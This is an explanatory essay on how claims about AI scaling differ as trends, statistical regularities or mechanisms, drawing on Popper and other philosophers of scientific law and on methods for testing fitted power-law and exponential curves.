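# Trends, statistical regularities and mechanisms in claims about AI scaling

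## What do trend, statistical regularity and mechanism mean in claims about AI progress?

Scaling in AI means making models larger, training them on more data and using more computation to train them. The models are mostly language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers, companies and forecasters make many numerical claims about scaling, and these differ in strength. They may claim that a quantity has been rising, that two quantities are related in a way that holds from one case to the next, or that something in particular produces the relation.

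A trend describes how something has changed over time. For example, *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models (the leading handful at any date) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A statistical regularity describes how quantities are related. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that every tenfold rise in computation lowered prediction error by the same proportion across a wide range of models that shared one type of network, one body of text and one training procedure. A mechanism explains why such a relation holds. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that error falls in this way because a model learns separate pieces of knowledge and skill, the common ones first, and each increase in scale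 lets it learn rarer ones.

### The three kinds of claim

The field has no agreed terms for these differences. Readers can use the division into trend, statistical regularity and mechanism to ask how much an author is claiming in a given sentence.

A trend is a direction or rate of change in one historical series. For example, the compute used to train frontier AI models has grown about fivefold a year. Supporting such a claim requires reliable measurements over a long enough period and a realistic margin of error; Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The claim does not imply that the rate will last. Growth has already slowed in another series on Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

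A statistical regularity is a quantitative relation between variables that recurs across independent cases within stated conditions and predicts data that weren't used to fit it. Time need not be one of the variables. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, could have trained their models in any order and in any year. The variety of the cases supports their claim: networks of very different sizes fell on one curve, and a fortyfold change in the ratio of width to depth made only a slight difference. They also left the single-layer models out of some fits and report that the curve still extends well in both directions. The conditions matter as much as the curve. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) states them carefully: for one family of networks (Transformers) on general internet text, "it happens that" raising model size, data and computation in the correct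 ratios gives smooth improvement along a power law. The phrase "it happens that" suits a regularity without an explanation. Philosophers disagree about what more such a relation would need to count as a law of nature.

A mechanism consists of the parts, activities and organisation that produce a regularity or trend, described well enough to say what would change that regularity or trend. This definition draws on *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which takes its examples from biology. In DNA replication, the double helix unwinds and exposes its bases, complementary bases bond to them, and after several more stages there are two helices. Each stage brings about the next, and if nobody can say how one stage leads to another, the explanation has a gap. The proposal by Michaud and colleagues has the same form. Its parts are pieces of knowledge and skill, called quanta,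 its activity is learning, and its organisation is the order in which the quanta are learned, from often useful to seldom useful. If the usefulness of the quanta falls off in a particular mathematical pattern, the error from the unlearned quanta shrinks along a power law.

Researchers have not settled whether large language models work like this. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the account on artificial data that they built to have the required structure, but they describe their evidence from language models as tentative. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports similar curves even for training data without the power-law structure that many explanations assume. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues, including Michaud, liken the power laws for loss to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found by measurement and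 explained only later. They write "We still do not know" about why loss follows a power law.

Sciences do not always progress from trends to regularities to mechanisms, as Kepler's and Boyle's laws might suggest. A well-understood mechanism may leave no trace in the overall figures because something else masks its effect. In artificial data from Michaud and colleagues, the task consisted of 500 subtasks, some far more frequent than others. The error on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped, at a different moment for each. The average error over all 500 fell smoothly, so the average alone would not reveal the sudden drops. A lack of data can also hide the benefit of whatever a larger network does to improve prediction. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when they enlarged a model and kept its data fixed. And a trend can have known causes without being a statistical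 regularity. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to more chips, longer training and better chips, but these causes do not make the rate of fivefold a year a constant.

### Loss, parameters, data, compute and benchmarks

Loss is a model's average prediction error on text it did not train on, and lower is better. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large sample. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token an equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

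Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. Training data is the text from which the model learns, and its size is measured in tokens. The same experiments used from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

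Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues derive a common approximation of six operations per parameter per token. One pass of their largest model over their largest dataset would therefore take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than two million times as much.

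A benchmark tests what a finished model can do, using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Loss and benchmark scores are different measurements, so a regularity in one does not guarantee a regularity in the other. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether models would get better at useful language tasks as loss continued to improve, and noted that a smooth loss curve might hide abrupt changes in ability.

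### Exponential growth and power laws

A quantity grows exponentially when equal stretches of time multiply it by equal factors. If *y* is the quantity, *t* the time in years and *g* the yearly growth factor, then

*y = a · gᵗ*

where *a* is the starting value. A power law relates two quantities in such a way that multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss *L* and training compute *C* it has the form

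*L = a · C⁻ᵏ*

where *a* is again a constant and *k* is the exponent, which sets how fast loss falls.

Exponential growth and the power law become straight lines on different kinds of chart. A logarithmic axis gives equal ratios equal distances, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of exponential growth gives log *y* = log *a* + *t* · log *g*, which is a straight line in *t*, so only the growing quantity needs a logarithmic axis. Taking logarithms of the power law gives log *L* = log *a* − *k* · log *C*, which is a straight line in log *C*, so both axes must be logarithmic. On ordinary axes, the power law drops steeply and then becomes nearly flat. A reader may mistake the flat part for the end of progress, although each tenfold increase in compute still reduces *L* by the same proportion.

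Doubling time is another way of stating an exponential rate. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows each year by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measured tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and found that the length of task AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. That is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. The paper's more exact doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly, so over three years the low end of that interval gives a 97-fold increase and the high end a 24-fold increase. A yearly growth rate can also be converted to a doubling time. Fivefold growth a year is a doubling every 5.2 months, the figure Epoch AI gives for training compute.

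The power law for loss is far flatter. Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.050 for training compute, assuming that compute is divided optimally between model size and data. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. A hundred times the compute lowers it by about 21%, because the second 11% reduction applies to an already lower loss. Halving the loss would require roughly a million (2²⁰) times the compute, if the power law held that far. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to level off eventually, because natural language is never wholly predictable.

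A regularity is easily mistaken for a trend when the two rates are combined. If compute grew fivefold a year and all of it were used to train models with the recipe of Kaplan and colleagues, loss would fall by about 8% a year. Plotted on a logarithmic axis against time, loss would form a straight line. That line would bend as soon as growth in spending on compute slowed, even though the relation between compute and loss had not changed.

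### What each kind of claim can predict

A trend can support a hedged projection. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and projected that AI systems would reach tasks that take a month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They called the extrapolation naive and warned that the trend might change and that their test tasks might not represent real work. They also noted signs of faster growth from 2024. Their caution is appropriate because past values alone do not show the conditions under which a trend would continue. The projection therefore assumes that whatever drove the growth will keep driving it at the same rate.

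A statistical regularity supports a conditional prediction within the range that researchers have tested. If a developer follows a given recipe with a given amount of compute, a suitably sized model and enough data, the loss will come out near the curve, regardless of the date or the developer's reason for spending the money. The prediction is less well supported outside that range. Kaplan and colleagues calculated one point by which their own formulas had to fail, because the curve for compute, if extended, falls below the loss that the curve for data allows. They put this crossing near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and many orders of magnitude beyond the models they had trained. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used several hundred times as much compute as the crossing point, so the 2020 fit is not direct evidence about training runs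 of the present size. Kaplan and colleagues conceded that it is hard to tell when the laws can be trusted without a theory, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) still describes the laws as "largely empirical" and their validity at larger scales as a concern.

A mechanism supports predictions about changed conditions, including untried ones. Michaud and colleagues propose that a network learns a quantum only if it has spare capacity for it and has been trained on enough examples that use it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this to training with a limited supply of unique text and derives that the benefit of a larger model should depend on how much unique text there is. The proposed mechanism also relates two exponents that curve fitting would estimate separately. If loss falls with the number of parameters at exponent *α*, it should fall with the amount of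 data at exponent *α*/(*α* + 1). In their artificial task, Michaud and colleagues set *α* to 0.4, which implies about 0.29 for data, and the measured curves roughly matched both exponents, with more scatter for parameters. The mechanism would be wrong if the exponents were not related in this way, whereas a curve can be fitted with almost any values of the two.

### How "scaling law" slides between the three

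In public discussion, people use "scaling law" for all three kinds of claim, sometimes in one sentence. *Scaling Laws*, leogao's entry on the web forum LessWrong, defines the term as the "observed trend" of some machine-learning architectures to improve along a "predictable power law" when "given more compute, data, or parameters", provided that none of these is a bottleneck. "Observed trend" describes past results. "Predictable power law", with the proviso about bottlenecks, states a regularity and one of its conditions. "Given more compute" describes something a developer does to a system. A reader can easily take it as an explanation of why performance improves, although the definition names no parts or activities that would produce the improvement.

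Specialists mix the words too. Kaplan and colleagues call their power laws "trends" in their abstract. The sentence on LessWrong is sound if read as a statement of the regularity. Because the power law contains no dates, the sentence supports a forecast about next year's models only when combined with a separate claim about how much compute developers will have by then.

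## What separates a law from a trend in the philosophy of science?

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the best-known distinction between laws and trends in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. He used "historicism" to mean the view that the social sciences should aim to predict history, and can do so by discovering the laws or trends behind events. His targets included Marxism and the belief in inevitable progress. He counted technical progress among the trends that had inspired historicism, so his argument applies readily to forecasts about AI.

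### Popper's distinction

For Popper, a law is a universal statement of the form "for every *x*, if *x* is *F*, then *x* is *G*", whatever the date or place. A trend is a singular statement that a quantity rose or fell over one stretch of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* treats this difference in logical form as crucial. A universal statement covers cases that nobody has observed yet, and one genuine counterexample refutes it. A statement about one period implies nothing about the next. If training compute grew fivefold a year between 2020 and 2025, a halt in 2027 would not make that statement false.

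Popper explained the role of laws with the example of a breaking thread, quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*. Someone hangs a two-pound weight on a thread, and the thread snaps. Explaining the break requires universal statements that any thread with a given structure breaks above a certain weight, and that for this structure the weight is one pound. It also requires what Popper called initial conditions, which are that this thread has that structure and that the weight was two pounds. The break follows only from the universal statements and the initial conditions together.

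Trends depend on initial conditions in the same way. Laws and a set of lasting conditions can produce steady growth for a long time, but the growth ends when the conditions do. Popper's example was Marx's claim that the means of production tend to accumulate. That tendency should not be expected to survive a rapid fall in population, which might happen for reasons outside economics. In Popper's view, the historicist's mistake was to believe in "absolute trends", which continue regardless of conditions. He recommended trying to imagine circumstances in which a trend would disappear. For growth in training compute, these might include a shortage of electricity or a loss of confidence among investors. Such circumstances may exist even if a forecaster cannot think of any.

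Popper also argued that a unique process cannot reveal a law. Scientists must test a proposed law on new instances, and the evolution of life or of a society happens only once. He wrote that watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, would not help anyone predict the butterfly. Entomologists can predict it because they have seen what became of other caterpillars. In AI research, Kaplan and colleagues could train another model to get another case, but nobody can rerun the years from 2019 to 2025 to see whether the length of tasks that AI agents complete would again double every seven months.

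### Eclipses, revolutions and discoveries

Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Most predictions in the natural sciences are conditional, but astronomers announce the dates of eclipses unconditionally. Popper argued that they can do this because they combine conditional predictions derived from laws with a statement that the required conditions hold.

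Over long periods, that second statement can be made only about systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. The solar system is one such system, because vast empty space separates it from other bodies and its planets repeat the same motions. Human society keeps changing in ways that do not repeat, so success in predicting eclipses gives no reason to expect success in predicting revolutions.

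By these standards, the AI industry is a poor subject for prophecy. It depends on chip factories, capital markets and governments, its methods change from year to year, and it has no earlier cycles to compare with the present one. A training experiment is much closer to the astronomer's case, because researchers can hold the recipe fixed, prevent outside interference and repeat the procedure.

Popper later added an argument that he considered a strict refutation of historicism. Dunning, in *In Defense of Developmental Sociology*, quotes its five steps:

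1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. There can be no historical social science that corresponds to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism therefore has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defended it by arguing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. For example, someone who could write down in 2026 the training method that researchers will discover in 2028 would already have discovered it.

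### Replies to Popper

Dunning, a sociologist, objected that this refutation is less purely logical than Popper claimed. Its first step is an empirical claim that a crude Marxist would reject, because he thinks ideas merely reflect economic conditions. Dunning also distinguished the contents of knowledge from its forms, meaning the general ways people think. A theory about how those forms develop would escape the argument, because it would not have to state any discovery in advance. Macdonald (1995), in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, points to a related defence by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger, which depends on the type of future knowledge involved.

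This reply has some force for AI. A forecaster may expect better training methods to halve the compute needed for a given result without knowing what the methods will be. Popper's argument rules out forecasts that depend on the content of a discovery, but it is weaker against forecasts of the overall rate of discovery. The forecaster still needs a reason to expect the past rate, which is itself a trend, to continue.

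Dunning also disputed the claim about uniqueness. No two crystals or stars are identical, yet scientists generalise about both, because whether two things count as the same depends partly on the concepts used to describe them. Sociologists could likewise compare tyrannies across the city-states of ancient Greece and test a hypothesis on several of them. Progress in AI can be treated as a single case or divided by laboratory or type of task into many. Those cases share chips, techniques and investors, though, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

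Hudelson gave another reply in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that Marx did not confuse trends with laws in the way Popper alleged and did not hold many of the doctrines that Popper called historicist. He also argued that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development cannot exist or that people cannot know them. This last point weakens Popper's sweeping conclusion about history but leaves the distinction between laws and trends intact, because a trend is not a law but may still result from laws that nobody has yet identified.

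A more practical objection is that people regularly forecast from trends, often successfully. Popper accepted that observing trends can be useful, but according to the encyclopedia's account, he held that they cannot support either conditional or unconditional predictions. That is too strict if forecasts are allowed to be uncertain. Dunning pointed out that if we have reason to expect the conditions behind a trend to last, we have reason to extend the trend.

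In *Philosophy and Ideology*, Jordan (1963) reserved "prediction" for conclusions that follow from laws and known initial conditions, and used "forecast" for a conjectural estimate that rests on a trend. A demographer, for example, assumes that the causes of births and deaths will stay roughly as they are and calculates next year's population. The estimate is fairly safe for the near future but less safe further ahead, because the conditions have more time to change and causes that the demographer left out have more time to matter. The uncertainty is hard to express as a probability, since even someone who knows several of the conditions cannot be sure of having found them all. One partial remedy is to measure how far off similar forecasts have been.

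Jordan also concluded that a successful prediction supports the theory it came from, while a successful forecast from a trend shows only that the trend has continued. If a new AI agent falls on the seven-month doubling line of Kwa and colleagues, researchers learn that the trend has lasted slightly longer, but they learn little about what sustains it.

Popper recognized that one trend can maintain another, so Dunning's complaint that he overlooked this is wrong. In the passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Popper wrote that the conditions behind a trend "may sometimes be trends" themselves. The growth of training compute is an example, because each of the causes that Epoch AI names for it has its own conditions and its own ways of ending.

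### Laws with limits

Popper's contrast suggests that a relation is a law only if it holds everywhere and always. The power law for loss would fail that test, since it holds for certain networks trained on certain data. Rozov (1997) agreed with Popper about trends but rejected this demand on laws. He observed that light spreads differently in crystals, liquids and gases, so a different relation applies when ice melts. Popper might answer that universal laws of optics cover all three. Rozov was ready to grant this in principle, but said that in practice scientists never deduce their results from such abstract laws. He proposed that historians look for local laws and establish where each one stops applying. Someone must also explain, he said, why one set of local laws gives way to another.

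Other philosophers have offered tests of lawfulness that a relation of limited scope can pass, and some of these tests can be passed by degrees. Not all of them separate the experiments on loss from the charts of capability over time.

#### Goodman: would it have held in other cases?

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that a statement can be universal and true without being a law. If every coin in his pocket on VE Day was silver, that gives no reason to think that a penny would have been silver if he had put it there. "All copper conducts electricity", however, supports the claim that an untested piece of copper would have conducted if someone had wired it up. Claims about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise are called counterfactuals. Goodman called a generalisation lawlike if observed instances of it give reason to expect further instances.

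The relation between loss and compute passes this test within its range. If Kaplan and colleagues had trained a model midway in size between two of theirs, its loss would have fallen close to the curve, and training such a model would test this prediction. The time-horizon chart does worse because it plots agents by release date. If a developer had finished an AI agent in March but delayed its release until September, its point would have moved six months to the right even though the agent would have completed the same tasks.

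Goodman's other famous example is a problem for both relations. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Goodman answered that people rightly prefer terms that have been used in many past generalisations, and he allowed that terms can be more or less entrenched in this way. Fitted curves raise the same problem. Points on an exponential or a power law also lie on a curve that matches it up to the last point and then flattens. The past data in the calendar chart and the loss curve are therefore not enough to determine how either continues.

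#### Lewis: does it belong to the best summary?

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis developed an idea of Frank Ramsey's and counted a generalisation as a law if it belongs to the best true systems for organising the facts of the world's history into axioms and their consequences. The best systems balance simplicity with strength, which is how much information they contain. A very simple system may contain little information, while a very strong one may be as long as a list of facts. Philosophers often illustrate the difference between laws and accidents with spheres a mile wide. Presumably no solid gold sphere of that size has ever existed or ever will, but only by accident. A sphere of enriched uranium that size cannot exist, because nuclear physics, which any good system would include, rules it out.

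Under Lewis's definition, a regularity either is a law or is not, although simplicity and strength are matters of degree. Neither AI relation is likely to be among the axioms of the best system for the whole universe. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender have proposed a version in which each science has its own best system, framed in its own vocabulary. The power law would be a good candidate for machine learning's best system, since it summarises a large number of training runs in a short formula.

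The calendar chart does better under Lewis's account than under Goodman's test, because just two numbers, a starting value and a doubling time, summarise several years of results. But Lewis's systems summarise all of history, including the future. If the doubling stopped in 2027, the exponential would be a poor summary of the complete record. And if someone found a compact account of how compute, data and training methods determine task length, the date would add nothing to it.

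#### Ceteris paribus laws: which other things must stay equal?

Many generalisations outside fundamental physics carry the phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". Economists say that when the price of a good rises, people buy less of it, ceteris paribus. Such claims risk being empty, because "other things being equal, *F*s are *G*s" may mean only that *F*s are *G*s except when they are not. One remedy is to list the conditions under which the claim holds. Another, which Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in the 1990s, is to require an independent explanation for every exception.

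A standing assumption of normal conditions can be harmless. Macdonald recounts the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example in defence of Marx's theory of history. If a meteor destroyed all human society, that would not disprove the theory that societies normally develop their productive powers. The assumption is harmless here because everyone can recognise a meteor without consulting the theory.

The conditions on the loss relation are at least partly of this harmless kind. Researchers can list the type of network, the source of the text and the need for enough data. If loss stops falling because the text has run short, they can confirm this by adding text. Forecasts from a calendar chart often carry the proviso "if progress continues as it has", which nearly assumes the conclusion. A forecaster can improve on it by naming conditions that other people can check before the date arrives, such as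 spending on training continuing to rise at its present rate.

#### Woodward: what happens after an intervention?

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward put less weight on whether a relation counts as a law than on whether it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold when someone intervenes on one of its variables. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. By contrast, pulling a spring with twice the force stretches it twice as far, and people can use this relation to predict the effect of changing the force, as long as they don't overstretch the spring. Invariance comes in degrees, since a relation may hold under a wide or narrow range of changes.

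An intervention must also affect the outcome only through the variable in question, and it must not coincide with other causes of the outcome. In a loss experiment, researchers set the number of parameters and the amount of data, train the model and measure its loss. Because they choose these values, a hidden factor such as the laboratory's skill cannot cause both the large models and the low loss. In a comparison of finished models from different companies, it could, since the companies with the most compute may also have the best engineers.

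Researchers change compute only by changing model size, the amount of data or the length of training, so the relation between loss and compute is definite only once they adopt a rule for dividing the compute. Their other settings must also suit small and large models equally well. If the learning rate, which governs how far each training step adjusts the parameters, were badly chosen for the large models alone, the curve would partly reflect that error. Even a clean intervention shows only that size and data affect loss, and explaining how they do so requires a mechanism.

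On a chart of AI capability against date, the date stands in for causes that changed over the years, including compute, training data, training methods and the software that lets a model use tools. Nobody can intervene on the date itself, and a finished model with fixed parameters does not improve if a laboratory delays its release. Different mixtures of the causes could have produced the same line, so a government cannot use it to predict the effect of a cap on compute, nor can an investor use it to predict the effect of doubling research staff. To answer such questions, researchers have to replace the date with the causes and vary them separately.

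#### Mitchell: how stable are the conditions?

Sandra Mitchell has argued, in *Dimensions of Scientific Law* (2000) and other work, that philosophers should stop sorting generalisations into laws and accidents. In her view, all generalisations depend on conditions, and they differ in how stable those conditions are. The conservation of mass and energy is near the stable end of the scale, and a generalisation about the contents of Goodman's pocket is near the unstable end. Mendel's rule that a parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene falls in between because it depends on a form of reproduction that evolution produced and could alter.

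On this scale, the loss relation and the time-horizon chart differ only in degree. The loss relation depends on a training recipe, which a laboratory can keep constant indefinitely. The trend in the chart depends on investment, chip supplies and new ideas, and no single organisation controls all of these. But a trend with durable conditions can outlast a regularity whose conditions people abandon. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every couple of years for decades, while many recipes for building neural networks fell out of use. Labels such as "law" and "trend" are therefore not enough to compare the loss relation with the chart, and the comparison requires investigating the conditions each depends on.

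#### Cartwright: what shields it?

Nancy Cartwright went further and denied that regularities are common in nature. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argued that they appear where a stable arrangement of parts operates repeatedly with little interference. She called such an arrangement a nomological machine, from the Greek word for law. Physicists can say precisely how a ball falls in a vacuum, but they have no comparable formula for where a banknote will land when the wind carries it across a square. People build most nomological machines, in laboratories and factories. The planetary system is a rare natural one, and Popper used it to explain why astronomers can predict eclipses.

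A training experiment is a nomological machine in this sense. Engineers fix the architecture, filter the text, repair hardware faults and restart runs that go wrong, and the smooth curve appears inside that arrangement. Cartwright's view gives no reason to expect the curve to hold outside it, for example when a developer changes the data halfway through. The AI industry as a whole is closer to the windy square. If its growth has been steady, some arrangement may be keeping it steady, and a forecaster should try to identify it.

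### Forecasts that combine a law with a trend

A forecast of the loss that AI models will reach by a certain date combines the power law for loss, *L = a · C⁻ᵏ*, with growth in compute by a factor of *g* a year, *C = C₀ · gᵗ*, where *C₀* is the present compute and *t* the number of years from now. Substituting one into the other gives

*L = a · C₀⁻ᵏ · g⁻ᵏᵗ*

A forecast of when loss will reach a given level gets its date only from the trend in compute growth. For example, cutting loss by 20% from today's level takes about 87 times as much compute, using the exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues and making the generous assumption that their relation still applies at present scales. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers will have that much in 2.8 years. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, sixfold and fourfold a year, they will have it in 2.5 or 3.2 years. If growth slows to twofold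 a year, it will take 6.4 years, and if growth stops, they will never have enough.

Errors in the power law add further uncertainty. With an exponent of 0.045, the same reduction would need about 142 times the compute, or 3.1 years of fivefold annual growth. But even if the exponent were known exactly, the date would still be as uncertain as the growth of compute. Someone who is 95% sure of the power law and 60% sure that compute will keep growing at the assumed rate can be at most 60% confident in the forecast on the basis of these two premises. Loss might still reach the target on time for a reason the forecast did not include, such as a better training method.

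This is Popper's analysis of the eclipse with one premise changed. The astronomer can make an unconditional prediction by combining laws of motion with the knowledge that the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. The forecaster of loss has a much weaker basis for one, because they combine a regularity with the assumption that a trend will continue. It is safer to state the claims about loss and compute separately, so that if the forecast fails, people can find out which was wrong. An extrapolation of capability against date does not allow this, because it combines the causes without measuring each one.

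## How can a fitted curve be tested?

The power law for loss and the growth rate of training compute both come from fitted curves. To fit a curve, researchers choose a type of equation, such as an exponential or a power law, and software finds the constants that bring it closest to the data. The software can do this for almost any type of equation, even an unsuitable one, so a close fit is weak evidence by itself. Forecasters also need to know whether the curve matches data that wasn't used to fit it.

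### Straight lines and R-squared

Authors often support a claim of exponential growth or a power law by showing that the data fall near a straight line on logarithmic axes. Many also report R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line fits no better than a flat line at the points' average.

Almost any steady rise produces a high R-squared, because most of the variation is the rise itself. Suppose a quantity is growing twofold a year at the start of a decade and fourfold a year at the end, speeding up evenly in between. On a logarithmic axis the curve bends upwards throughout, yet a straight line fitted to it has an R-squared of 0.99. If growth then stayed at fourfold a year, the line would be too low by a factor of ten after five more years.

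Checking the errors would have revealed a problem, since the points lie above the line at both ends of the decade and below it in the middle. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes using such patterns to detect a changing slope in a loss curve before a developer relies on the curve to plan a larger training run.

### Tests for power laws

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, developed stricter tests for one kind of power law, the power-law probability distribution. A probability distribution describes how often values of different sizes occur, such as how many cities have more than a million people. They drew 100 values from each of three distributions, only one of which was a power law, and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They concluded that a straight line is necessary for a power law but not sufficient.

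Their procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the exponent, along with the smallest value above which the power law applies.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one in the same way, and count how often it lies further from its own fit than the real data do. If this happens in 10% of cases or fewer, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with other distributions by calculating how probable the data would be under each, and check whether the difference is too large to be chance.

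Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws. Seven failed the second step, including the sizes of forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but most were also consistent with another distribution. The power law was truly convincing for only one data set, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. For all but one of the 24 data sets, the tests could not rule out a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve.

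A common rule of thumb is that a power law should stay roughly straight on a log-log plot while both quantities change at least a hundredfold. The relation between an organism's size and its metabolic rate easily passes this test, since it extends from bacteria to whales, and biologists also have a theory of why it should hold. Without a theory, the cause of even a well-tested power law is hard to infer, because many mechanisms can produce the same exponent.

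#### What carries over to performance curves

Unlike a distribution of city sizes, a loss curve relates two measured quantities, and researchers choose the values of one of them, compute. The formulas that Clauset and colleagues give for estimating exponents apply to random draws from a distribution, so they can't be used here. Their warning against ordinary line fitting also applies less to loss curves, which are not histograms. They showed that fitting lines to histograms of artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5 gave estimates between about 1.2 and 1.5. Line fitting is a reasonable way to estimate a loss curve if the errors are similar in size along the curve and independent of each other.

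The hundredfold rule can't be applied literally here either, because with the exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues, a hundredfold fall in loss would take 10⁴⁰ times the compute. But the data must still cover a wide enough range for rival curves to differ by more than the measurement error, which is the reason for the rule.

For some loss curves a straight line is not even necessary. Many formulas include an irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes:

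*L = L∞ + A · C⁻ᵏ*

Here *L∞* is the irreducible loss, and *A* and *k* are constants. On logarithmic axes this curve flattens as it approaches *L∞*. It becomes straight if researchers subtract *L∞* from every measurement, but they must estimate *L∞* from the same data. An estimate chosen to make the line straight can hide a bend that would remain if they subtracted the true value.

The general method of Clauset and colleagues still applies to loss curves. Researchers can simulate data from a fitted curve, check whether the real data deviate from it more than the simulated data do, and compare the curve with other formulas. Their warning about extrapolation also applies, because two formulas can be indistinguishable within the range of the data and still give enormously different answers beyond it.

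### Exponential or S-curve?

The most familiar example of such a pair is the exponential and the S-curve. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, slows as it approaches a ceiling and then levels off. If *E* is the value of an exponential at some date and *K* is the ceiling, the standard S-curve that matches that exponential at the start has the value

*S = E / (1 + E/K)*

While *E* is small compared with *K*, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves nearly coincide. Rearranging the formula gives *E = S / (1 − S/K)*, so the relative gap between the curves depends only on the fraction of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached. The delay in the last column assumes the seven-month doubling time from Kwa and colleagues.

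| S-curve's share of its ceiling | Exponential divided by S-curve | Delay of the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1 month |
| 25% | 1.33 | 3 months |
| 50% | 2 | 7 months |
| 90% | 10 | 23 months |

When an S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it differs from an exponential by 11%, the same gap that releasing every model about a month later would produce. Nobody could detect that gap in a series where neighbouring models often differ by much more. The S-curve takes about 22 months to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to half, and by then the two curves differ by a factor of two. Early data therefore cannot distinguish the curves, and a forecaster who waits for clear evidence of slowing will get it only when much of the growth is over.

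An S-curve always fits early data at least as well as an exponential, because an exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling. A good fit therefore does not show that growth will level off. The estimated ceiling will also be nearly arbitrary, because any ceiling far above the latest data gives almost the same curve so far. Evidence about the ceiling has to come from elsewhere, such as the maximum score on a benchmark or the supply of electricity. Forecasters who disagree about whether time horizons follow an S-curve partly disagree about such evidence.

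### Curves with breaks

Growth can also change pace without approaching a ceiling. A structural break is a point after which the relation that fitted earlier data no longer fits. If a quantity has doubled every seven months and then starts to double every fourteen, a forecast from the old rate will be about six times the actual value three years after the change. A single line fitted to data from both sides of the break gives an average rate that describes neither period.

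Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that builds such changes into a scaling curve:

*y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)*

In this formula, *x* is the quantity that researchers scale up, such as compute or data, and *y* is a measure of performance. The first part, *a + b·x^(−c₀)*, is a power law with a limit *a*. The symbol ∏ means that one copy of the expression after it is included for each break, and the copies are multiplied together. For each break, *dᵢ* sets where it occurs, *cᵢ* sets how much the slope changes, and *fᵢ* sets how gradual the change is. With *a* subtracted from *y*, the curve on logarithmic axes is a series of nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends.

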